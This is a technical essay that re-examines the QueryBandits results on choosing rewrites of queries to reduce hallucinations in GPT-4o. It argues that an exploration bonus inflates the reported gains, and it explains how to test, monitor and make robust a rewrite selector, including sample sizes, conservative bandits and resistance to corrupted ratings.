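On TruthfulQA with answer options, the best fixed rewrite, Simplify, scores 83.4%. Thompson sampling without context is reported at 88.7%, a lead of more than five points that is hard to attribute to luck over 1,050 queries. Subtracting Thompson sampling's excess of 0.065 gives 82.2%, slightly below Simplify, as expected of an algorithm that mostly uses Simplify and sometimes tries a worse rewrite.

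The win rates have the same problem. No fixed rewrite beats the baseline on much more than half of all queries, and picking one at random would win about 41% of the time. Yet EXP3 without context wins 86.5% of the time. It could reach that rate only if different rewrites won on almost every query in different scenarios and lost heavily in the rest, and the regret table shows no such pattern.

The bonus can explain these win rates because it turns ties into wins. Suppose the baseline and the rewritten query both lead to a correct answer and earn a reward of 1. If the learner's reward includes a bonus of 0.098, the rewritten query scores 1.098 and counts as a win. A loss smaller than the bonus also becomes a win.

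For example, suppose a policy's true reward is higher than the baseline's on 12% of queries, equal on 75.5% and much lower on 12.5%. On average it does about as well as the baseline. Its true win rate is 12%, but the bonus raises it to 87.5%. The published win rate may be close to the share of queries on which rewriting did no serious harm. It is also unclear how many queries that percentage covers, because the 2025 version defines the win rate on 100 test queries and the 2026 version doesn't give a number.

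### The summary totals

The adjusted reward, as the paper defines it, includes the bonus. Contextual Thompson sampling leads no rewriting by 90 points, which is less than the largest possible bonus of 105, so the lead doesn't show that the algorithm produced better answers. Picking one of the five rewrites at random for every query would score about 705 in reward, the average of the fixed rewrites, plus about 104 in bonus. That total of about 809 would beat six of the nine bandit algorithms and be only 10 below the best.

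Regret should not include the bonus, but in the same table it seems to be the oracle's reward minus the adjusted reward, which does include it. Adjusted reward plus regret is within half a point of 955 for all 15 policies. If regret excluded the bonus, the sum would be about 955 for a fixed policy and up to 1,060 for a learner that spreads its choices. If so, exploring reduces the reported regret whether or not it improves any answer.

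It is also possible that neither column contains the bonus, despite the first one's name. The 90-point gain would then be real, but EXP3 without context would also have to earn 65 points more than the best fixed rewrite overall. Going by the table of regret per query, choosing the best rewrite separately in each scenario would add only about 7 points.

The two regret tables also differ in a way that the bonus can't explain. For no rewriting, one table's total regret of 225.85 over about 1,050 queries works out to 0.215 per query, while the other table gives an average of 0.144. A different number of queries wouldn't explain the gap, because the average rewards in the two tables are nearly the same. The oracle may have been stronger in one calculation than in the other, so any corrected figure is an estimate.

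### Early exploration as an explanation

Cho and colleagues noticed that their contextual learners seldom had the lowest regret per query. They attribute this to exploration, explaining that the learners have slightly higher regret early in the run but reach higher accuracy at the end, while fixed rewrites avoid the regret that comes from trying bad options.

This can't explain the mismatch if both tables cover the same queries. Trying a bad rewrite lowers a policy's reward and raises its regret by the same amount, so their sum stays the same. The explanation could hold only if the accuracy table covers the end of each run and the regret table covers all of it. The 2026 version doesn't describe such a split, and states that all metrics are averages over the runs.

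Even with a split, the numbers would require an odd pattern of learning. The oracle's average reward across scenarios is 0.681 + 0.144 = 0.825, so a final accuracy of 0.766 would mean a final regret of 0.059. Thompson sampling's regret averages 0.153 over the whole run, and picking rewrites at random would give 0.165. If Thompson sampling had stayed at the random level and then dropped to 0.059, the drop would have come after about 930 of the 1,050 queries.

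MathQA, a set of mathematics problems with answer options, provides a sharper test because the five fixed rewrites have similar regret, from 0.103 to 0.118, so exploring them adds little regret. LinUCB's regret is 0.106, about what a mixture of them would give, but its reported accuracy is 78.7%, close to the oracle's 79.6%. For both figures to be right, LinUCB would have had to end the run choosing a successful rewrite for nearly every query that had one, without noticeably lowering its overall regret.

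Exploration also does not easily explain the size of the excess. Always using Expand loses 18 points relative to no rewriting on OpenBookQA and less than one point on MathQA, so exploration should lose far more points in some scenarios than in others. For contextual Thompson sampling, however, the excess is nearly constant across scenarios.

The reproducibility statement in the 2026 version lists the prompts, features, reward definition and model settings, but no code or record of individual rewards. With such a record, anyone could set the weight of the bonus to zero and recalculate every table.

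### What the learners gained

Subtracting each policy's regret from the oracle's 0.825 estimates the policy's average reward without the bonus. The table uses the average of each policy's 16 published regrets. Some of these averages differ from the ones printed in the paper. For contextual Thompson sampling, for example, the printed average is 0.160, but the 16 entries average 0.153.

| Policy | Average regret | Estimated reward |
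|---|---|---|
| Always Simplify | 0.143 | 0.682 |
| Always Paraphrase | 0.143 | 0.682 |
| No rewrite | 0.144 | 0.681 |
| Thompson sampling without context | 0.147 | 0.678 |
| Thompson sampling with context | 0.153 | 0.672 |
| LinUCB | 0.158 | 0.667 |
| Random choice of rewrite | 0.165 | 0.660 |
| Always Disambiguate | 0.165 | 0.660 |
| Always Clarify Terms | 0.168 | 0.657 |
| Always Expand | 0.207 | 0.618 |

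On these estimates, contextual Thompson sampling does 0.9 points worse than never rewriting, whereas the paper reports a gain of 8.5 points. The summary totals give nearly the same result. Subtracting a typical bonus of 0.094 per query from the algorithm's total of 819 leaves about 720, compared with 729 for no rewriting.

The 0.9-point difference could be due to chance. Treating the 16 scenarios as a sample gives a 95% interval from 1.9 points worse to 0.1 points better. Cho and colleagues also seem to have run each algorithm only once per scenario. In the 2025 version, they say they pooled results across datasets because reordering the questions within a dataset added only trivial randomness. The data therefore don't establish that the selector does harm, but if the correction is right, they rule out a gain of several points.

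The algorithm did learn something, since its regret is lower than that of random choice in 15 of the 16 scenarios, by 1.2 points on average. The largest gains are on PIQA (4.7 points), which tests everyday physical knowledge, and OpenBookQA (3.3 points), where Expand does the most damage. The algorithm may mostly have learned to use Expand less. A fixed policy of paraphrasing or leaving the query alone avoids Expand from the first query, without any learning.

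On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the selector seems to help. Its estimated reward is 0.580, compared with 0.547 for the baseline. But all five fixed rewrites also beat the baseline, and Simplify alone gets most of the gain, with an estimated reward of 0.574.

Cho and colleagues present the benefit of context as a main finding, citing the drop in win rate from 87.5% to 81.7% when Thompson sampling can't see the features. The bonus alone could produce this drop, because the version without features concentrates on fewer rewrites. That version has lower regret per query in nine scenarios, higher regret in six, and the same regret in one. Its lower average regret comes largely from TruthfulQA with answer options, so the results don't clearly favour either version. A longer run might still show a benefit from context, since 1,050 queries may be too few to learn 85 weights.

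A bandit's varied choices don't show that different queries need different rewrites, because an algorithm that has learned little will also vary its choices, and may keep doing so if the rewrites are about equally good. The fixed policies provide better evidence: Simplify has the lowest regret of them in seven scenarios, Paraphrase in four, no rewriting in four and Disambiguate in one. Picking the best fixed policy for each scenario in hindsight would reduce average regret from 0.144 to 0.135. That is roughly the most that choosing by task could gain, and some of it is luck, since the best of six noisy results tends to look better than it is.

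The correction also affects a comparison with other methods on TruthfulQA. It lowers LinUCB's score from 88.8% to about 79.2%, below the 80.7% that GPT-4o reached with no rewriting. Cho and colleagues compare the 88.8% with 54.2% for TruthX, which edits a model's internal representations. TruthX ran on Llama-2-7B, a much weaker model, and they acknowledge that gains on weak models may not carry over to strong ones. Their test also uses selected and reworded questions, so its scores are not directly comparable with those on the ordinary benchmark.

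### The effect of fixed rewrites

Fixed policies receive no exploration bonus, so the correction doesn't change their results. Cho and colleagues conclude that some fixed rewrites can make hallucination worse, and both regret tables support this. Disambiguate, Clarify Terms and Expand all have more regret than no rewriting. Paraphrase and Simplify have slightly less, but the difference is too small to matter.

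Expand does the most harm. It has more regret than the baseline in 15 of the 16 scenarios, all except BoolQ, and loses 6.3 points on average. The loss is 18.1 points on OpenBookQA, 16.8 on PIQA and 12.8 on TruthfulQA with answer options. In scenarios with a fixed choice of answers, the average loss is about eight points, twice as much as in the others. This may be because the added detail fits some answer options badly or the inserted placeholders distract the model, but Cho and colleagues don't report a count of such errors.

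These losses are in reward, so they may overstate the number of extra wrong answers if expanded questions lead to wordier answers. But text similarity makes up 40% of the reward, so wordiness alone could explain the loss on OpenBookQA only if the text similarity scores fell by 0.45 on average. Some of that loss almost certainly comes from fewer correct answers.

Other studies have found both harm and benefit from rewriting every query. *Same Task, Different Statement* (2026) tested eight models on problems restated without changing the task. On average, the models solved 56.0% of the problems as originally stated. When the best rewrite from each of three families was applied separately to every problem, the average rose to between 60.5% and 68.6%, depending on the family. These results come from the study's training set, so they may be somewhat optimistic, but they show that a well-chosen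 fixed rewrite can help, although the five tested in QueryBandits did not.

An oracle that could also keep the original statement reached between 68.2% and 73.5% within the same families. *Same Task, Different Statement* attributes the gap to forced rewrites that often turn right answers into wrong ones. In a separate test on GPT-4o-mini, free paraphrases did worse than the original wording, which is consistent with rewording gaining little when it has no specific purpose.

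*Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (2026) found a similar split in document search. Rewriting lowered a standard measure of ranking quality by 9.0% on one dataset, where the original queries already used the documents' vocabulary and the rewriter replaced it. On another dataset, rewriting raised the measure by 5.1% because it brought the queries' terms closer to those in the documents. A simple rule that decided when to rewrite from features of the query avoided the worst losses, but did not reliably beat never rewriting. Even perfect decisions would have gained only about three points. The corrected QueryBandits result is similar, although the task there is answering questions, because its selector also avoids bad rewrites but does not beat the unchanged query.

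### Unchanged benchmark questions

In separate runs, Cho and colleagues gave the selector the benchmark questions in their original wording and added an arm that leaves the query unchanged. The contextual algorithms soon chose this arm almost every time, and rewriting rarely improved accuracy. Cho and colleagues infer that GPT-4o had memorised the questions from its training data, so any change to the wording removed an advantage. They therefore used reworded questions in the main experiments.

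Memorisation is plausible, since these benchmarks have been public for years. But the paper doesn't make clear whether these runs used the questions selected for the main experiments. If they did, the selection would be enough to produce the result. GPT-4o had answered every selected question correctly in the original wording and failed on one to three of the five rewordings, so the unchanged query would start 20 to 60 percentage points ahead of a typical rewording, even for a model that had never seen the benchmark.

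The algorithm might prefer the unchanged query even if the model hadn't memorised the questions. People wrote the original questions with some care, and a rewriter can lose a detail or introduce an ambiguity. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could repeat the test on questions written after the model's training ended. If the algorithm still preferred the unchanged query, memorisation could not be the reason.

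In either case, the preference for the unchanged query doesn't depend on the exploration bonus, which would favor other arms over one the learner keeps choosing. This preference also matters more to an operator than the results on reworded questions, because real users don't usually send a machine's rewording of a question that the model is known to answer correctly in another form. If their queries are more like the original benchmark questions, leaving the query unchanged may often be the best of the six options, and the main experiments didn't include it.

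## Testing and running a rewrite selector

An operator can avoid most of the problems in the QueryBandits results by separating learning from testing. While a selector learns, its choices keep changing, so its average score mixes early mistakes with later improvements. A separate test of the finished policy, scored only on correctness, shows how often users would get correct answers.

### Testing a frozen policy

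The test has five steps:

1. Draw queries at random from real traffic, without screening them for difficulty or sensitivity to wording. Divide them into training, validation and test sets, and keep near-duplicates in the same set.
2. Train the selector on the training set and choose its settings on the validation set. Use the same data to pick the best fixed rewrite.
3. Freeze the selector's weights, and switch off exploration and any exploration bonus.
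4. Answer every test query three ways: unchanged, with the best fixed rewrite, and with the selector's choice. If two of these send the model the same text, use one answer for both.
5. Have people mark the answers against a trusted source, without knowing which version produced them.

Taberner-Miller divided the ParetoBandit data in this way, with 8,374 prompts for training, 1,785 for validation and 1,824 for the test.

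Comparing the selector with a fixed rewrite matters because the selector may beat the no-rewrite baseline only by learning that one rewrite is good for every prompt. Always using that rewrite would then work as well, without a tagger or a bandit algorithm. The operator should choose the fixed rewrite before the test, because the highest test score would be partly luck and would make the selector look worse than it is.

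To measure the difference in accuracy between two versions, reviewers need to mark only the pairs whose answers differ, because pairs with the same answer add nothing to that difference. They need to mark a random sample of the other pairs only if they also want to estimate each version's overall accuracy.

One test measures one trained policy. Training on the same queries in another order may produce a different policy, so a claim about the learning algorithm requires several training runs. Taberner-Miller repeated each experiment with 20 random seeds.

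### Repairs, harms and abstentions

A change in average accuracy combines repairs, where a wrong answer or an abstention becomes a correct answer, and harms, where a correct answer becomes a wrong answer or an abstention. The invented results below are for 2,000 test queries. Rows show the outcome without rewriting, and columns show the outcome with the selector.

| Without rewriting | Selector right | Selector wrong | Selector abstains | Total |
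|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1,320 | 60 | 20 | 1,400 |
| Wrong | 110 | 330 | 10 | 450 |
| Abstains | 10 | 70 | 70 | 150 |
| Total | 1,440 | 460 | 100 | 2,000 |

Accuracy rises from 70% to 72%. The selector repairs 120 answers and harms 80, so two users lose a correct answer for every three who gain one. Wrong answers also increase, from 450 to 460, because the model abstains less often and is usually wrong when it answers instead. The selector is a net harm in uses where a wrong answer is more than four times as bad as a correct one is good.

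Reading some of the 80 harms is often more useful than measuring accuracy to another decimal place. For example, if most of them come from Expand inserting placeholders, the operator can fix the instruction or drop the rewrite.

Averages can also hide damage to a small group of users. In a random sample of 2,000 queries, a group that makes up 2% of traffic has only about 40. The operator can add extra queries from important groups, as long as the overall average weights each group by its true share of traffic. It is best to name these groups before the test, because checking all 17 QueryBandits tags at the usual 5% significance level would produce at least one false alarm about 58% of the time if the checks were independent.

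### How many queries the test needs

Suppose the operator wants an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 2 percentage points, at a 5% significance level. If one group of queries goes to the selector and a different group goes unchanged, each group needs about

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · p(1 − p) / δ²

queries, where p is the accuracy and δ is the gain to detect. The value 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With p = 0.70 and δ = 0.02, n is about 8,200 per group, or 16,400 queries in total.

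Answering the same queries both ways takes far fewer, because hard questions are then equally hard for both versions. The required number becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · d / δ²,

where d is the share of queries on which one version is right and the other is not. In the example above, d is 200/2,000 = 10%, so n is about 1,960. The 95% interval for the gain in that example runs from about 0.6 to 3.4 points.

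| Share of queries whose result changes | To detect 1 point | To detect 2 points | To detect 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,920 | 980 | 436 |
| 10% | 7,840 | 1,960 | 871 |
| 20% | 15,680 | 3,920 | 1,742 |

One QueryBandits scenario has 1,050 queries. If results changed on 10% of them, a paired test could reliably detect only gains of about 2.7 points or more. A pilot of a few hundred queries gives a rough estimate of d, the share of queries whose results change. The operator should then fix the number of queries in the test and wait for it to finish, because stopping as soon as the difference looks significant makes a false positive much more likely.

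The same formula shows why subgroups need extra queries. Detecting a 10-point loss in a group where 30% of results change takes about 235 queries from that group. If the group makes up 2% of traffic, a random sample would need nearly 12,000 queries to include that many.

### Measuring a selector in live use

Users, topics and models change, so a test result becomes less reliable over time. One safeguard is to leave a random 5% of live queries unchanged and compare their outcomes with the rest. If the selector chose these queries instead, it might choose the easy ones, and the comparison would then partly measure query difficulty.

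The two live groups contain different queries, so the larger sample size applies. If 5% of queries are left unchanged, collecting 8,200 unchanged queries takes 164,000 queries in total. Measuring accuracy needs fewer queries if a random sample of about 2,000 live queries is answered a second time in the background, which gives a paired comparison. The random 5% is still useful for outcomes that depend on what the user saw, such as whether a customer came back with the same problem.

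Logs can also show how a different policy would have done, provided the system recorded the probability of each choice when it made it. The method is inverse-propensity weighting, which uses the same division as the importance weighting in EXP3. For n logged queries, the estimated average reward of a new policy π is

V(π) = (1/n) · Σ r_t · π(a_t | x_t) / p_t,

where r_t is the reward, p_t is the recorded probability of the rewrite the system used, and π(a_t | x_t) is the probability that the new policy would have used it. If the new policy always makes a definite choice, each matching query counts as r_t/p_t and every other query counts as zero.

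For example, a system handles 1,000 queries, half of them with nested clauses, and picks Paraphrase with probability 0.8 and Simplify with probability 0.2. The operator wants to know how accurate the system would be if it simplified queries with nested clauses and paraphrased the rest.

| Query type | New policy's choice | Times logged | Correct | Probability | Estimated correct out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
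| Nested clauses | Simplify | 100 | 60 | 0.2 | 60/0.2 = 300 |
| Other | Paraphrase | 400 | 320 | 0.8 | 320/0.8 = 400 |

The estimate is 700 correct answers out of 1,000, or 70%. Averaging the 500 matching queries would give 380/500 = 76%. This is too high because the easier queries make up 80% of the matching queries but only half of real traffic.

This estimate needs no new answers, but its standard error is about 3.9 points, compared with 1.4 points for running the new policy on 1,000 queries. It therefore needs about seven times as many queries for the same precision. Small selection probabilities increase the noise, as they do in EXP3. With ε-greedy exploration at 10% and five rewrites, each rewrite other than the favourite has only a 2% chance of being chosen.

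Plain LinUCB gives its chosen rewrite a probability of 1 and the others 0, so its logs contain no evidence about how another rewrite would have done on the same kind of query at that moment. Choosing a rewrite at random for a small share of queries fixes this. Thompson sampling already chooses at random, but its probabilities have no simple formula, so the system has to estimate them by repeating the draw many times for each query. The log should also record the versions of the answering model and the judge, since an estimate of a rewrite's performance under one version may not hold for the next. Any error in the judge also carries over into that estimate.

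### Limiting harm while the selector learns

Trying rewrites on live queries gives some users worse answers. Conservative bandit algorithms limit this loss relative to a default option, which here is leaving the query unchanged. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, require that

μ(a_1) + … + μ(a_t) ≥ (1 − α) · μ₀ · t

after every round t, where μ₀ is the default's mean reward and α is the share of it that the operator is willing to lose (not the α in LinUCB). The rule applies throughout the run, so the algorithm can't lose heavily at first and make up for it later.

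Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, applies the rule in three steps:

1. It finds the arm that ordinary UCB would use.
2. It adds up cautious estimates of the mean rewards of all its choices so far, including the proposed one. Each estimate is the lower end of a confidence interval.
3. If the total is at least (1 − α)·μ₀·t, it uses the proposed arm. Otherwise, it uses the default.

With a baseline accuracy of 70% and α = 0.05, the total reward must average at least 0.665 per query, so each unchanged query adds a surplus of 0.035. The algorithm has no data on a new rewrite, so it assumes a reward of zero and needs a surplus of 0.665 before trying it, which takes 19 unchanged queries. As evidence accumulates, the cautious estimates rise, and a good rewrite eventually also adds to the surplus.

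For K rewrites and T queries, Wu and colleagues prove a regret bound of order

√(KTL) + KL/(αμ₀),

where L grows with the logarithm of T. The first term is the usual cost of UCB and the second is the price of caution. They also prove that some extra cost of order K/(αμ₀) is unavoidable in the worst case. With five rewrites, 10,000 queries, 95% confidence and the simplest of their choices for L, the two terms are about 1,800 and 9,200 before constant factors, so the bound guarantees nothing on a run this short. However, the actual cost of caution is small when the default is nearly as good as the best rewrite. If the best rewrite is 2 points better, even an algorithm that never rewrites loses only 200 correct answers over 10,000 queries.

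Too much caution can still prevent learning. According to *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020), a conservative algorithm called CLUCB often uses the default for a very long time before exploring. When the most promising arm fails the safety check, another arm may pass, and the algorithm learns more from using that arm than from using the default. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the rule to problems with contexts, where the default can be an existing policy, such as simplifying long queries and leaving the rest unchanged.

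The rule protects reward, which can differ from accuracy. If a judge scores unchanged queries accurately but overrates Expand by five points, an algorithm that keeps its score at 66.5% could have an accuracy of only 61.5%. The rule also applies to the average over all queries, so it permits large losses on a rare kind of query. An operator who knows that certain queries are risky, such as those about medicines, can exclude them from exploration.

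### Forgetting old rewards

After a model update, old rewards can keep a selector attached to a rewrite that no longer works. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, analyse two versions of UCB that forget. Sliding-window UCB uses only the most recent rounds. Discounted UCB gives recent rewards more weight, and estimates each arm's mean as

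Σ γ^(t−s) · r_s / Σ γ^(t−s),

where both sums run over the past rounds s in which it used that arm, and γ is slightly below 1. They also prove that any policy whose regret is logarithmic on an unchanging problem must have regret of at least order T/log T when abrupt changes can occur. An algorithm that becomes very confident in a stable world explores too rarely to notice that the world has changed.

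ParetoBandit applies discounting to LinUCB with γ = 0.997, so a reward keeps about 37% of its original weight after 333 queries and 5% after 1,000. The system also raises its uncertainty about models it hasn't used recently, so it eventually tries them again. Taberner-Miller tested it by lowering Mistral Large's scores by about 18% for 608 prompts, with no other sign of a problem. With a moderate spending limit, the share of prompts going to Mistral fell from 71% to 50%. After its scores returned to normal, its share rose only to 54% over the next 608 prompts, and the system's average reward was 0.863, compared with 0.885 before the drop. The spending limit caused part of this slowness by keeping the system from moving more prompts to Gemini.

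Rewrites usually differ by much less than 18%, so discarding old rewards makes it harder to tell which rewrite is better. If a selector keeps only the last 1,000 queries and uses five rewrites equally, it has about 200 rewards for each. Near 70% accuracy, the standard error of the difference between two rewrites is then about 4.6 points, so the selector could never reliably detect a 2-point improvement.

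If the operator knows when the model changes, restarting the selector is simpler than using windows or discounting. *A Simple Approach for Non-stationary Linear Bandits* (2021) finds that restarting achieves the same regret guarantee as either method for linear bandit algorithms. Before switching to a new model version, the operator can also run the test set on it with every wording and set the new starting weights from the results.

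A fixed set of questions with known answers can reveal unannounced changes. Running the same 310 or so questions before and after a suspected change would usually detect a 5-point shift in accuracy if 10% of the results switched between right and wrong. The operator should also have the judge rescore some stored answers. If the new scores differ from the old ones, the judge has changed and the answering model may be unchanged.

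### Dishonest feedback

When rewards come from user ratings, someone may submit false ones. A few early false complaints can mislead UCB. If they make the best rewrite look bad, the algorithm rarely uses it again, so it collects few honest ratings to correct the mistake.

*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018) introduced the total corruption C, the sum of all changes an attacker makes to the rewards, as a measure of an attack's size. If the attacker reverses 100 ratings between 0 and 1, C is 100. In *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019) present BARBAR, an algorithm whose regret for K arms is at most of order KC plus roughly the usual regret without an attack. It works in increasingly long stages and estimates each arm's value using only rewards from the previous stage, which limits the damage from earlier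 false ratings. It also never drops an arm for good, so it keeps trying arms that an attacker has made look bad.

As written, BARBAR is a poor choice for a small selector. With five rewrites, 100,000 queries and 95% confidence, the settings in its proof make the first stage about 48,600 queries long, and the algorithm picks rewrites at random throughout that stage.

*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He et al., 2022) adapts linear algorithms to the same threat. Its method gives less weight to rewards from unfamiliar queries, where a single false rating could move the estimates most. If the operator knows the total corruption C, regret is of order d√T + dC for d features, apart from logarithmic factors. If C is unknown, the method keeps its usual guarantee only while C is at most about √T. For 100,000 queries that limit is about 316, and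 an attacker who reverses 1% of the ratings brings C to 1,000. The paper proves that any algorithm with near-optimal regret on honest rewards has the same limitation.

The regret bound in a more recent paper, *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (Tani and Futami, 2026), still grows in proportion to C. The paper's algorithm handles occasional extreme rewards as well as false ones, and its computation per query doesn't grow over time. The protection against extreme rewards adds little for rewriting, where rewards already lie between 0 and 1.

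These algorithms handle a limited attack better than a permanent bias. A judge that always overrates one rewrite adds corruption each time that rewrite is used, so C grows in proportion to the number of uses and the guarantee eventually fails. Ordinary precautions may help more. An operator can limit how many ratings each account contributes, delay updates until someone has checked a sample, and compare ratings with verified answers for each rewrite. The safest choice is to learn only from verified answers and use ratings to flag possible problems.

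### What rewriting costs

Cho and colleagues give the average number of tokens that QueryBandits uses per query.

| Step | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original query | 19 | 3% |
| Tagger output | 110 | 16% |
| Rewriter input and output | 57 | 8% |
| Answer input and output | 249 | 36% |
| Judge input and output | 252 | 37% |
| Total | 688 | 100% |

Only about a third of the tokens go to answering the question. The table omits the tagger's instructions, so the real overhead is larger. After freezing the policy, an operator can drop the judge for most queries. That leaves about 436 tokens, still 75% more than the answer step alone. Users also wait longer, because tagging and rewriting have to finish before the model can start its answer.

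Cho and colleagues put the cost at about $0.00035 per query, or $0.51 per million tokens. This looks too low, because OpenAI charged $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-4o in late 2024. At those prices, the answer step alone would have cost about $0.0018 per query.

The bandit algorithm itself takes very little time. ParetoBandit chooses and updates its estimates in about 43 microseconds. It computes its context with a small embedding model instead of a large language model, so the total delay before each answer is about 10 milliseconds. A rewrite selector could also use an embedding model to avoid the tagging call, but it would still have to produce the rewrite.

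### Other uses for the same budget

A selector should also outperform other methods that cost the same, such as retrieval or repeated sampling. Cho and colleagues don't compare QueryBandits with either at equal cost.

How much a stronger model helps depends on the current model. In Taberner-Miller's 2026 tests, Llama 3.1 8B had an average judged quality of 0.793 at $0.00003 per request, Mistral Large scored 0.923 at $0.0005, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.932 at $0.015. Switching from Llama to Mistral gained 13 points for about a twentieth of a cent more per request, but Gemini scored less than one point above Mistral at about 30 times the price. These scores are a judge's ratings, not verified accuracy. On TruthfulQA with answer options, Cho and colleagues list 66.5% for GPT-4o mini and 81.4% for GPT-4o.

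**Repeated sampling.** A system can sample three direct answers and return the most common one. This takes about 750 tokens, slightly more than one QueryBandits query with its judge. If each attempt has a 70% chance of being right and all wrong attempts agree, the majority is right 78% of the time. With a 30% chance per attempt, that falls to 22%. Voting therefore helps on questions the model usually gets right and hurts on those it usually gets wrong. It also needs varied answers, but Cho and colleagues ran GPT-4o with little randomness, so three attempts would often be identical. The 2025 results from Watson and colleagues suggest that repeated sampling offers almost as much room for improvement as rewording, but a system gains only if it can pick out the right answer.

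**Retrieval.** At the GPT-4o prices above, the tagging and rewriting in the token table cost about as much as 600 input tokens, or roughly 450 words of retrieved text. The search costs extra. Retrieval is a better use of the money than rewriting when the model lacks the fact, since rewording the prompt can't supply it. Retrieval helps less when the model can already answer correctly without it, and irrelevant documents can make the answer worse.

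Letting the model reason before it answers may recover facts it has stored but otherwise fails to recall, as Calderon and colleagues found in 2026. The reasoning adds output tokens, which usually cost more than input tokens.

The operator can include all of these options in the paired test by running the same 2,000 queries with each one, adjusting the settings until the costs are about equal, and comparing repairs and harms. Checking a sample of the baseline's errors helps the operator decide what to try first. Retrieval may help with missing facts, and more reasoning or a calculator may help with arithmetic mistakes. If a query is ambiguous, a rewrite can only guess what the user meant, so it may be better to ask the user.

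### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's scores rise but verified accuracy doesn't | The judge prefers the style of some answers | Judge errors for each rewrite separately |
| Accuracy rises while abstentions fall sharply | Rewrites encourage guessing | The number of wrong answers |
| A large gain in testing disappears in live use | The test used questions chosen for their sensitivity to wording | A random sample of real queries |
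| The selector beats no rewriting but not the best fixed rewrite | The context adds nothing useful | Whether a fixed rule is enough |
| A selector without context clearly beats every fixed rewrite | The reported reward includes a bonus | Correct answers alone |
| Scores fall for every rewrite and for unchanged queries on the same day | The answering model or the judge changed | New scores for stored answers |
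| One rewrite's ratings change suddenly | A few accounts are sending false feedback | Ratings by account |
| An estimate from logs is above 100% or depends on a few queries | Some choices had very small probabilities | The largest weights |
| A conservative selector almost never rewrites | The permitted loss is too small, or there is too little evidence | The surplus and the confidence intervals |
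| Choices stay evenly spread after thousands of queries | The rewrites are about equally good, or the selector explores too much | Verified accuracy of each rewrite |
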